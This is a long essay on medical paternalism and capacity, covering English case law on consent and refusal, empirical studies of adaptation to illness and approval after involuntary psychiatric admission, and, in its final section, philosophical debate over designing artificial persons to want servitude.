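Courts have used three standards for what doctors must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. The UK Supreme Court abandoned the first in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 per cent chance of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her this, because she thought the risk of serious harm was very small and that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

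The Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk of a treatment, and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this patient would. Doctors may withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, but they may not use that exception to prevent her from making a choice they consider bad for her. The obstetrician prevented a request that she thought mistaken, rather than overriding a refusal. This kind of paternalism is much easier to practise and harder for a patient to detect.

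### Mistaken but autonomous

Patients also misunderstand good explanations. Many writers on medical ethics infer that decisions based on such mistakes are not fully autonomous. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, disagrees, arguing that ignorance and false belief can undermine consent but not autonomy, by which he means self-direction.

Taylor's example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knows raccoons only from Disney cartoons, and thinks they are as small as chipmunks. When he sees ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. If false beliefs reduced autonomy, whether Seamus was directing himself would depend on how big raccoons are. Taylor thinks it has to depend on facts about Seamus, or on what other people are trying to do to his mind. On this view, a doctor who lies about a drug's sexual side effects to get her patient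 to take it reduces his autonomy, because she is directing his decision. She doesn't reduce it if she believes the same falsehood and tells it to him in the same words.

Consent requires more than self-direction. Taylor imagines a woman whose religion forbids anyone to break human skin intentionally. She agrees to a biopsy of a growth on her lung, thinking that it involves only a tube down her throat. Her doctor doesn't know she thinks this. She directs herself throughout, but when she wakes up and finds a wound, she can rightly say that she never consented to it, because her consent depended on the procedure being what she thought it was.

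Taylor does not think every missing fact has this effect. A person who agrees to date Jill, unaware that Jack is available and that she would have preferred him, has still consented to date Jill. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon never mentions that a drug would work just as well has consented to surgery. She has a serious complaint against him, but it differs from that of the woman with the wound. English law makes a similar distinction and usually treats a failure to mention risks or alternatives as negligence, not assault.

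The raccoon argument will not convince anyone who thinks autonomy includes some success in carrying out one's plans, since Seamus failed to do what he set out to do. But separating the two ideas helps with the case of the man who misunderstood his operation. Consent gives a doctor permission to operate, so she has no permission if a mistake invalidates the patient's consent. She also doesn't gain permission when a mistake invalidates his refusal. To operate against a mistaken refusal, she needs some further justification, and in English law that normally means showing that he is not competent.

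### The test of capacity

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, uses the word "capacity" for competence. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do one of these things:

1. understand the information relevant to it;
2. retain that information;
3. use or weigh it in making the decision;
4. communicate the decision.

The inability must also result from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works. Even if Enoch is right that injustice has made the hungry woman's preference less than fully her own, an unjust upbringing is not such an impairment or disturbance, so the Act would give doctors no power over what she eats.

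Under the Act, a person is presumed to have capacity, and anyone who denies it must prove that she more likely than not lacks it. Capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. Before others treat her as unable to decide, they must do whatever is practicable to help her decide, and they may not treat her as unable "merely because" her decision is unwise.

The word "merely" seems to allow an unwise decision to count alongside other evidence of incapacity. English judges have been wary of this, and in 2014 Mr Justice Peter Jackson warned against letting "the tail of welfare wag the dog of capacity", meaning that concern for a person's welfare should not decide whether they have capacity. The danger is greatest with the third ability, because weighing things very strangely can look just like being unable to weigh them.

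### The woman who refused dialysis

In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald had to distinguish between the two. C was about fifty, had been married four times, and cared most about her looks, money and a life that "sparkles". Within a year she had breast cancer, went through a bitter break-up, and lost her business and her home. She took an overdose of paracetamol with champagne on a beach. She survived, but her kidneys failed and she needed dialysis three times a week.

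C's liver consultant estimated an 85 to 95 per cent chance that her kidneys would recover, though he thought it would fall below 20 per cent if they had not recovered within three months. Without dialysis she would probably die in five to ten days. C refused to continue dialysis. To force it on her, doctors would have had to sedate her almost to unconsciousness each time.

Two psychiatrists thought C lacked capacity because she could not weigh her good prognosis. She insisted that there was no hope and would not imagine a future in which she recovered. A third psychiatrist disagreed, but explained his reasoning so poorly that the judge relied mainly on his record of what C had said.

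MacDonald decided that the hospital had not proved its case. According to the medical records, doctors had been less consistently optimistic than the psychiatrists assumed. On 2 November a doctor told C that nobody could predict how long recovery would take, and the next day she said that the time for recovery had passed. On other occasions she had accepted the good prognosis but said that she didn't want the life that would follow. Her other reasons for refusing included pain, exhaustion, and fear of lifelong dialysis and of growing old. MacDonald held that a patient who is able to weigh a piece of information may decide how much weight to give it, including none.

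This seems right about her values. Her daughters testified that the decision was entirely in keeping with how she had always lived, so her unusual priorities could be explained without an illness. There was also evidence that she could respond to argument. She first refused dialysis in September, but changed her mind after her father and a friend intervened and someone spent an hour talking with her about her chances.

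C may not have had to make a final decision in November. She had tried to kill herself two months earlier, after a series of disasters, and another few weeks of dialysis might have shown whether her kidneys would recover. Feinberg would have let the state keep her alive long enough to establish whether her choice was voluntary, and might have wanted longer than the court took. Under the Act, however, a court has no further power over the decision once it finds the patient competent. MacDonald pointed out that C's doctors could still try to persuade her. She died about two weeks after the hearing.

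### A refusal that comes from anorexia

Peter Jackson had overruled a patient two years before his warning about the tail and the dog, after finding that she lacked capacity. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012) describes her as an intelligent, articulate 32-year-old who had studied to be a doctor. She had severe anorexia, a personality disorder, and alcohol and opiate dependency, and had eaten no solid food for over a year. Her parents and care team believed that further treatment would not help and that she should die in comfort. She had twice tried to make a binding advance refusal of treatment.

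The Oxford blog Practical Ethics notes that E fully understood her situation. She was not seeking death, but she did not want to be force-fed, partly because it reminded her of the sexual abuse she had suffered as a child. Jackson found that she lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight overpowered every other consideration and left her unable to weigh the case for eating. He ruled that doctors could lawfully feed her, using physical force or sedation where necessary. *Judge orders that anorexic woman can be force-fed* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2012) reports that this would last "not less than a year". The case note *Re E (Medical Treatment: Anorexia)* puts her chance of successful treatment at 20 to 30 per cent.

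C and E both knew that they would die, and neither changed her mind. On the judges' findings, C compared survival with other things and ranked it below them, while E could not make the comparison. An outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell the two cases apart. Jackson admitted that a person with severe anorexia may face a Catch-22, because deciding not to eat proves that she cannot decide. Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity* reports a similar ruling from 2023 about a woman known as Beatrice. She was living on 260 calories a day and knew that she would certainly die if she went on, but the judge found her incapable of deciding about food.

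Doctors can avoid this circularity by looking for evidence of incapacity other than the refusal itself. A doctor might find that a patient reasons well about everything except food, or that she describes the fear as something that has taken her over. Such evidence better supports the finding that she lacks capacity to decide about eating than a finding that she lacks capacity to decide about a year of force-feeding. A healthy person could also refuse force-feeding because she dreaded reliving sexual abuse, and capacity is supposed to be assessed one decision at a time.

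Incapacity does not settle what doctors should do, either. Jackson still had to decide what was best for E, and *Anorexia* (Butler-Cole, Wenban-Smith and Kohn, 2024) quotes him as saying that he would not have overruled her wishes if further treatment had been futile. That resembles Groll's view of Carl, whose refusal could carry great weight without binding his doctors. Force can also fail to help the patient. In a more recent case, published by the National Archives, seven members of staff took part in restraining and tube-feeding a young woman twice a day, with little benefit because she had learned to bring the food back up.

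### A patient who did not believe her doctors

C accepted, at least some of the time, that her doctors might be right, but Sudiksha Thirumalesh did not. She was nineteen, had been studying for her A levels, and had a rare, incurable degenerative disease. By the summer of 2023 she had spent about a year on a ventilator in intensive care. Her doctors were certain she was dying and wanted to move her to palliative care. She said she wished to "die trying to live" and wanted a chance at an experimental treatment in North America.

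Two psychiatrists thought Sudiksha had capacity. One of them had at first reported that she lacked it, but he changed his mind when he met her. Mrs Justice Roberts nevertheless ruled that Sudiksha, who died five weeks later, lacked capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* quotes the judge's reasoning that Sudiksha could not use or weigh the information because she did not believe it.

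Her parents appealed, and the Court of Appeal set the ruling aside in *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (King, 2024). Lady Justice King found that the supposed requirement of belief came from a 2007 judgment that had misreported an earlier one. Disbelief may be evidence that a patient can't understand or weigh what her doctors tell her, but it isn't proof. King also held that Roberts had not given good enough reasons for rejecting the psychiatrists' unanimous opinion about a fully conscious young woman with no identifiable mental illness.

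A patient can explain exactly what her doctors predict, and why, and still think they are wrong. Yet this ruling goes further than the one about C. C's doctors disagreed with her mainly about what made life worth living, whereas Sudiksha very much wanted to live and, on the medical evidence, was mistaken about how to do it. Even many opponents of paternalism would be willing to correct a mistake about means. Under the Act, however, the cause of the mistake matters, and hers was a hope she shared with the people she loved and trusted rather than a disorder.

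Finding that she had capacity would not have given her the treatment she wanted, since a competent patient can refuse what doctors offer but can't make them provide something else. But the ruling does make it harder to treat disagreement with a doctor as a symptom. In *CT (Capacity), Re* (Theis, 2025), the Court of Protection considered a similar problem with "insight", a word that assessors often use although it isn't in the Act's test. An assessor who thinks a patient lacks insight still has to show which of the four abilities is missing.

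### Blood and the will of God

A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion may want to live as much as Sudiksha did. She may also agree with her doctors on all the medical facts, including that she will probably die without blood. She refuses because she believes the Bible forbids transfusions.

That belief is either true or false, so it isn't simply a value. Taylor points out that Catholics do not believe the Bible forbids transfusions, so at least one of the two groups is wrong. Hardly anyone concludes that the mistaken group's members cannot make their own medical decisions. If a false belief were enough to make a patient incompetent, a judge would have to determine what God wants before ruling on whether she may refuse a transfusion.

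A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood on religious grounds differs from a patient who refuses it because he thinks every transfusion causes a fatal infection. Doctors can show him the infection rates, and if he accepts them he will probably change his mind. They therefore have good reason to keep arguing with him, and to wonder what is wrong if he can't take the figures in. Infection rates have no bearing on the Witness's reason for refusing. Doctors should defer to her because medical training gives them no special knowledge of what God commands, even if there is a fact about it. It also gives them no special knowledge of whether life is worth living without sparkle.

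One might instead say that a forced transfusion would ruin the Witness's life by her own standards. The Stanford entry notes that this isn't always true, because some Witnesses believe they must refuse blood but don't believe that God would punish them, or that they would lose their integrity, if others forced it on them. Doctors may not transfuse these Witnesses against their will either.

A refusal made on religious grounds is not necessarily voluntary. MacDonald began his judgment about C with Lord Donaldson's statement in *Re T* (1992) that an adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". T, who was twenty and had been in a car accident, refused blood after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal let doctors transfuse her, partly because it thought her mother's influence had undermined the refusal.

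Doctors can make the opposite mistake by never asking the patient. In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood transfusions in writing. While an ambulance was taking her to a Madrid hospital, doctors there obtained a judge's permission for whatever treatment would save her. She was conscious when she arrived, but nobody told her about the order or asked what she wanted, and surgeons gave her blood. The Court found unanimously that Spain had violated her rights, because the judge had decided on incomplete information and no one had properly considered whether she could decide for herself.

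### Should riskier choices need more competence?

The Act sets the same four abilities for every decision. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1989 that patients should need more competence when their choices are more dangerous, much as Feinberg required dangerous choices to be more voluntary. Suppose a man with early dementia has an infected appendix. He understands that surgeons want to remove it and that he will then feel better, but he keeps losing track when they explain what will happen if they don't. On this sliding scale, he may be competent to accept the operation, which is safe, but not to refuse it.

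Critics reply that this is hard paternalism in disguise. How well the man can reason does not depend on how much danger he is in, so a doctor who raises the standard because he might die is weighing his good against his choice. It also seems odd that he could be competent to say yes but not to say no, since to answer properly either way he has to compare the same two futures.

Some defenders answer that the two tasks are not equally hard, and compare the man to a tightrope walker who can cross with a net but not without one. This doesn't help much, because the net makes a fall less harmful without making the rope easier to walk.

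A better reply is that the danger affects how sure doctors need to be, not how much ability the patient needs. Let *p* be the probability that he is competent, K the badness of forcing treatment on a competent man, and L the badness of letting an incompetent man come to harm. The expected cost of overriding him is *p*K, and the expected cost of respecting his refusal is (1 − *p*)L. Overriding him is therefore better only if *p* is less than L/(L + K). The figures below are invented:

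| | K | L | Respect the refusal if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing treatment for a rash | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Refusing an appendix operation | 3 | 9 | 0.75 |

This is not hard paternalism, because if doctors know that a patient is competent, *p* is 1 and they must respect his refusal however large L is. It also removes the puzzle about yes and no. If the man accepts the operation, doctors may go ahead without claiming that he is competent, because if he isn't, the operation is in his best interests anyway.

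This reply is weak because doctors are never quite certain that a patient is competent. If L is 297 and K is still 3, they may override anyone whose competence is less than 99 per cent certain, and few frightened patients would meet that standard. But if the Stanford entry is right that a refusal of surgery deserves respect even from someone who could not validly consent to it, then K is much larger than 3 when surgeons have to hold a man down, and holding him down is a serious wrong even if he is incompetent. English law avoids these calculations by fixing the threshold at 0.5 for every decision. This protected C, whose case even the hospital's lawyer called finely balanced.

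Whether the badness of a choice may lower *p* is a separate question. Neil Pickering and two colleagues argued in 2022, using C as their example, that an apparently very harmful decision should sometimes lead doctors to judge a patient incompetent. Their argument has some force, because people who refuse a safe treatment that would save their lives are probably more likely to be confused or ill than people who accept it. MacDonald held that a fatal refusal is not in itself evidence of incapacity, because treating it as evidence would penalise people for being unusual.

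Both positions allow doctors and judges to treat a terrible choice as a reason to investigate, as Feinberg's policeman did with the man who was about to chop off his own hand. The findings should then replace the first impression. Once C's daughters had explained how her refusal followed from what she had always cared about, the judge could learn little more about her ability to decide from how bad the choice was. Bob's doctor may likewise question him for longer about refusing the feeding tube than she would have if he had agreed to it. But if his answers show that he understands the risks and has weighed them, she can't treat the refusal itself as further evidence that he is unable to decide.

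## Who judges a person's interests better, and do people later approve?

C, the woman who refused dialysis, did so partly because she expected pain, exhaustion and a life without sparkle. Her liver consultant expected her kidneys to recover. The judge did not have to decide who was right, because the hospital had not proved that she was incompetent. People who want to override someone for her own good usually think they can judge her interests better than she can, and they often add that she will be glad of it later. Researchers have tested both claims.

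### Imagining dialysis and living with it

Healthy people generally think that illness is worse than sick people say it is. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients put their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues tried to find out why. Healthy people might underestimate how much they would get used to dialysis. Patients might exaggerate, perhaps to avoid sounding like complainers to their caregivers. Or the two groups might use the scale differently, so that a patient whose standards have dropped says "very pleasant" where a healthy person would say "slightly pleasant".

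The researchers recruited 49 patients on dialysis three times a week, and matched each with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random times, once in every 90 minutes of the day for most participants, and asked them to rate their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). This gave them little chance to misremember their mood or pretend it was better than it was. Afterwards both groups estimated their average mood in various real and imagined situations.

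| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| The same week, as they remembered it | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The healthy people thought dialysis would lower their mood from 0.67 to −0.38, a fall of more than a point. The recorded difference between the groups was 0.13, which could be due to chance. A sample of this size had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.23, so the patients may have been slightly less happy, but a difference of a whole point is very unlikely.

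The study is strong evidence against the idea that patients exaggerate, since they remembered their week just as they had recorded it. Healthy people remembered theirs as worse than it was, which explains a small part of the gap. But the study can't rule out that patients used the scale differently. Riis and colleagues doubt that they did, because in other research the gap grew when the points on the scale were defined more clearly. To hide a fall of one point, patients would have to describe neutral moods as slightly pleasant all week.

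Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part. Most of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire instead, and their average mood was 0.74, so the volunteers were probably not unusually cheerful. However, everyone in the study had been on dialysis for at least three months, so it missed people who had found it unbearable and stopped.

These results undermine an outsider's claim that a dialysis patient's contentment is a delusion. But they also weaken Mill's claim that people know their own interests best, because someone new to dialysis, much like the healthy volunteers, is predicting a life she hasn't lived and will probably predict it too gloomily. Even long experience doesn't fully correct the error. The patients thought they would have been at 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people recorded.

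Healthy people can misjudge what living with an illness would be like, which adds another mistake to the predictable ones that Conly would let governments correct. Doctors can make the same mistake because most of them are healthy too. A doctor has an advantage only if she knows how patients with the condition usually fare, and she can share that knowledge with the patient.

Being in a good mood doesn't settle whether a person finds their own life worth living, either. Riis and colleagues point out that people also value meaning, achievement and identity. C might have accepted that she would be in a reasonably good mood within a year and still have refused, because she didn't want to be that sort of person.

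### Disability and locked-in syndrome

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, asked why many people with serious disabilities say that their lives are good when most outsiders think otherwise. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. This shows that a person with a serious disability can have a good life by their own standards. But interviews with disabled people can't show how far outsiders misjudge them, or whether those who gave high ratings had really adapted or were using the word "good" differently.

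*Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) reports that 86 per cent of people paralysed by injuries high in the spinal cord rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17 per cent of emergency staff expected this. Gill helped to compile the figures for Not Dead Yet, which campaigns against assisted suicide, so the selection may be biased. Still, emergency staff treat people soon after the injury and seldom see them five years later, which could easily produce such a gap.

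Locked-in syndrome is a harder test because it leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed, often able to communicate only with her eyes. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises a survey of 65 such patients by Bruno and colleagues (2011), in which 72 per cent said they were happy and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40 per cent were dissatisfied with their part in social life. Seven per cent wanted euthanasia, and 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

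If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 per cent (72 + 58 − 100) were happy and still didn't want resuscitation. So a doctor can't conclude that a locked-in patient wants to be resuscitated because she is happy, or that she is miserable because she refuses.

A single survey cannot show whether such happiness lasts. For *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) questioned 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported the same or a better quality of life, and those with the worst physical handicaps in 2007 did no worse than the others. Patients rated themselves on a scale from the worst period of their own lives to the best. This makes it harder for them to rate themselves highly merely because other patients are worse off, though they may misremember how good their best years were. The results also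 exclude patients who died between the surveys, some of whom may have been the unhappiest.

Even people who know a patient well seem to make this error. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that patients' quality of life is better than their caregivers and relatives assume. Doctors often consult caregivers and relatives when a patient can't speak for herself.

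Outsiders can also overestimate how well a person is doing. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients were in pain, and most of those 25 said they did not tell clinical staff about it. A doctor who had learned from the happiness surveys that locked-in patients do surprisingly well might not think to ask about pain.

### Consent from the future

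A paternalist may accept that people usually know how they feel now and still predict that the person whose choice he overrides will later agree with him. In his 1972 essay, Dworkin used this idea to limit what parents may do. He described their paternalism as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of their restrictions, and called this later agreement "future-oriented consent". Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977, but other philosophers criticized it so heavily that hardly anyone defended it afterwards.

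An intervention may create the approval that is supposed to justify it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting to whatever he has done to them. Cult members do something similar when they restrict their children and teach them to value the restrictions. Ordinary parents do this too, so a critic can't simply reject all approval that an upbringing has produced.

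Chwang answers the brainwashing case by giving more weight to the victims' opinion before the brainwashing than to their opinion after it. Children have no earlier opinion, so he looks at how they came to approve and discounts the approval if its cause bypassed their reason. He adds that brainwashing would also invalidate consent given in advance, yet nobody concludes from this that advance consent is worthless.

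That is a fair reply about brainwashing, but Chwang doesn't say which other causes are acceptable, and the hungry woman's case depends on that. Suppose an agency makes her eat under supervision for five years, and she comes to think it was right. If it had left her alone, she might have gone on defending the custom and been glad that nobody interfered. Neither outcome involves anything like brainwashing. But if she would approve of whatever happened, the agency can't use her approval to decide what to do.

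The evidence about adaptation makes this problem worse. If people can get used to dialysis or paralysis, they can probably also get used to what a paternalist does to them. A better test would require both that the person will approve if others interfere and that she will regret it if they don't. The man at the bridge passes, because he would thank whoever stopped him and, if he survived the fall, would wish that somebody had. Many smokers would pass too, but it is much less clear that the hungry woman would.

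Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. In one example, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. The owner is glad to have lost the bag but may still demand compensation. For Chwang, what matters is that a person doesn't mind what was done, meaning that she gives up her complaint about it.

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, thinks even this is not enough. In her example, a man agrees to surgery to repair his broken nose but clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is good at predicting what patients will like, reshapes the nose anyway. The man loves it and has no wish to sue. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him. She then imagines that the man is upset for a few years until his anger fades, and objects that Chwang's view would imply that, because his anger faded, the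 surgeon had never wronged him.

Sun seems right that later approval cannot turn a refusal into consent. But her example does not rule out a more modest claim by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who argued that if enough patients later approve of coercive treatment, this may show that others were right not to give their refusals too much weight. On this view, later approval is evidence about the refusal, so it matters how many patients approve.

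### What psychiatric patients say afterwards

Psychiatrists have long defended involuntary treatment with the "thank you" theory, the idea that patients will be grateful once they recover. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested it at two psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission, including 140 admitted involuntarily, and interviewed 270 of the 433 (62 per cent) again some weeks after they had gone home.

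Of the 64 patients who said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed it changed their minds the other way, so the changes were not just random. But 61 per cent of the involuntary patients who had denied needing hospital still denied it.

On average, the patients reported as much coercion as before and felt no better about how others had treated them. Those who changed their minds are therefore unlikely to have done so only because a better mood made them speak well of everything. A patient can conclude that she needed to be in hospital and still resent how she got there.

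Among patients who initially denied needing hospital, those who felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds (44 per cent, compared with 72 per cent of those who did not feel coerced). This is a problem for the "thank you" theory, because later approval was less common among the patients whose coercion most needed justifying.

A much larger project recruited 2,326 involuntary patients between 2003 and 2005 at hospitals in eleven European countries. Interviewers later asked them to rate whether their admission had been right, from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). After one month, 55 per cent gave a score above 5. After three months, 63 per cent did, while about 11 per cent chose exactly 5 and 13 per cent chose 0.

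The share who approved after three months ranged from 46 per cent at the Swedish site to 86 per cent at the Italian one. Differences in diagnosis, initial symptoms and social circumstances did not explain the range. Approval may therefore depend on how staff treat patients, on the legal procedure, or on how people in different places answer such questions. If kinder treatment raises approval, a hospital may have a high rate because it treats coerced patients decently, even if the coercion was unnecessary.

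Approval doesn't prove that patients benefited much, either. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change* (Kallert, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) found that patients' symptoms improved only to a limited extent after coerced admission. *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) also found limited health and social gains over a year. Neither result shows what would have happened without admission, and some patients might have become much worse.

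Eating disorders are closer to the case of E, the woman whom a judge allowed doctors to force-feed. Guarda and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, questioned 139 patients when they entered an eating disorders programme and again two weeks later. At first, 46 did not agree that they needed to be there. Two weeks later, 20 of those 46 had changed their minds (17 of the 30 adults but only 3 of the 16 patients under eighteen).

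Renewed eating may partly explain this quick change, since starvation affects how people think. But the adults were all legally voluntary patients. Families, doctors or employers had often pressed them to come, but that is much milder than a year of force-feeding. The patients were also still on the programme when they answered the second time, and may have been learning which answers its staff wanted. Fewer than half of the 299 potential participants completed both questionnaires. Those who completed only one had stayed 12.5 days on average, compared with 22 for those who completed both, so many of them had probably left before the second questionnaire.

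### A hundred involuntary patients

A high approval rate can conceal how few people changed their minds. Working back from the percentages that Gardner and colleagues give, about 56 per cent of their involuntary patients already agreed at admission that they needed to be in hospital. Applying their other percentages to 100 involuntary patients gives roughly these numbers:

| | Said at admission that they needed hospital | Said at admission that they did not |
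|---|---|---|
| Later said they had needed it | 53 | 17 |
| Later said they had not | 3 | 27 |

Of the 100 patients, 70 later approved of their admission, but 53 of those had thought all along that they needed to be in hospital. The hospital overruled 44 patients' judgment about what they needed, and only 17 of them later approved. The European figures may also include patients who agreed from the start, because the interviewers first asked whether admission had been right a month after it happened.

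Whether 17 out of 44 is enough depends on how one compares the good done to each person who later approves (G) with the wrong done to each person who never does (W). If only these two things count, overruling all 44 is justified when 17G is greater than 27W, which means W must be less than about 0.63 times G. If 63 out of every 100 people overruled later approved, W could be up to about 1.7 times G. Someone who considers a few weeks in a locked ward a small harm compared with the good of saving a life will think both conditions are easily met. On Feinberg's view, no approval rate could justify detaining a person whose refusal was voluntary enough, though a high rate might suggest that few of these refusals were.

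The calculation favors the hospital because it assumes that none of the 17 were wronged, though they may still feel that others treated them badly. It also can't show which of the 27 were mistaken. Gardner and colleagues could not identify patients whom doctors had admitted in error, and some of the 27 may have been right that they didn't need to be in the hospital.

The people missing from these studies could change the approval rate considerably. At the European sites, 4,651 patients were eligible, but 728 left before anyone could interview them, 771 were too unwell, and 826 refused. At three months, only 1,497 patients answered whether their admission had been right. For every 100 eligible patients, about 20 said it had been right, 12 did not, and the views of the other 68 are unknown. The true approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 88 per cent.

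Neither extreme is likely. In England, patients the researchers didn't interview resembled the others in age, sex and diagnosis. But these traits don't show how angry a patient is, and people who refuse to speak to a researcher on a locked ward probably include some of the angriest.

None of these studies followed similar patients whom doctors had not detained. Some of those patients might have recovered at home and been glad to avoid detention, while others might have bitterly regretted being left at liberty. Without data on such patients, nobody can apply the test of whether a person would approve of interference and also regret its absence. Randomly choosing whom to detain would provide the comparison but would be very hard to defend ethically.

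Even a reliable approval rate would mainly support soft paternalism. If a patient changes her mind as she recovers from an acute illness, that is some evidence that the illness caused her refusal. We can infer little from this about Bob, who understood the feeding tube and had no temporary condition affecting his judgment.

### Television and wife-beating

A woman who approves of her own subordination isn't ill either, so she has nothing to recover from, but she might change her mind if she learned more or had better options. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed individual women in rural India for three years as cable television reached some of their villages. After it arrived, women accepted wife-beating in fewer situations, were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and reported more autonomy. Some of the effects were as large as the difference normally associated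 with about five years of education.

*Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the suggestion that viewers may simply have imitated the ways of life they saw, without the programmes having to argue for them. That fits Baber's view that many women accept beatings only because they don't know that people elsewhere live differently. But the women may instead have learned which answers educated interviewers prefer, or television may have replaced one unexamined set of attitudes with another. A survey of attitudes can't easily distinguish these possibilities. Someone who thinks the new attitudes are better will probably welcome them even if they are unexamined.

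Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of Jensen and Oster's results from the same data. But they found no effect on uneducated women, and a smaller effect on tolerance of violence when they built the measure differently. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog defended the original measure, an index of six questions about when a husband may beat his wife. It argued that Jensen and Oster had reported a strong result for the whole index, so they did not need to pick out favourable parts.

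The result for uneducated women matters more here than the dispute about the index, because theorists of adaptation usually have these women in mind. Their attitudes may be more deeply held than Baber thinks. They may also have had fewer chances to act on what they saw, or the effect may have been too small to detect, since Iversen and Palmer-Jones worried about statistical power. An outsider who expects the hungry woman to change her mind once she sees how other women live therefore has some evidence about villages in general but little about her.

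## Beings made to want their situation

The hungry woman might have wanted something else if she had seen how other women live, or if her parents had fed her as well as they fed her brothers. Some philosophers have asked what follows if someone designs a being from the start to want the life it has. Nobody can make the same comparison for that being, because if its designers had chosen other desires, they would presumably have made a different being.

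In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, a talking cow made to want to be eaten recommends parts of its body to diners, then cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. Most of the philosophical literature is about artificial persons, meaning machines that matter morally as much as human beings do. Its writers assume such machines for the sake of argument and don't claim that anyone has built one.

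### Petersen's laundry robot

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that it would be permissible to build artificial persons who want to do work that humans find unpleasant. He imagines a robot that loves clean laundry and comes to someone's home hoping to do some. He points out that human desires can seem odd too, such as our fondness for dried leaves in hot water. He thinks intelligence is roughly the ability to adapt in pursuit of one's goals, whatever they are, so a being could be as intelligent as a human and still care mainly about laundry.

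Petersen agrees that slavery is wrong, but argues that a slave works against his will and a robot designed to want to serve doesn't. He also condemns changing an existing person's desires to make them servile. His defence covers only beings that have wanted to serve since they came into existence, so their designers overrode no earlier wishes.

The usual objection is that this would also justify engineering humans to enjoy menial work, like the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen also feels that would be wrong, but he can't find a moral theory that explains why and also condemns the robot's makers. A Kantian has to say either that the robot can set its own ends, in which case letting it wash clothes respects them, or that it can't, in which case using it is no worse than using a washing machine. An Aristotelian can say that engineering turns humans away from their natural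 function, but robots have no function except the one their designers choose.

A follower of Mill could object that a robot designed to enjoy laundry has only the lower pleasures. Petersen replies that its designers have added a contented life to the world without taking higher pleasures away from anyone. He doubts that this makes the world worse, since adding a dolphin doesn't, and a dolphin's pleasures are presumably lower still. He admits that anyone who accepts this reply is well on the way to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

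Petersen later wrote that he put little weight on people's unease about such servants, because gut reactions have a poor record in ethics. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, replies that people can reflect on and refine these reactions, and that instinctive sympathy has also helped drive moral reforms. Petersen himself warns that people who stood to profit from robot servants would have a strong incentive to find them acceptable, and he would err on the side of caution if the dispute continued.

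### Desires borrowed from someone else

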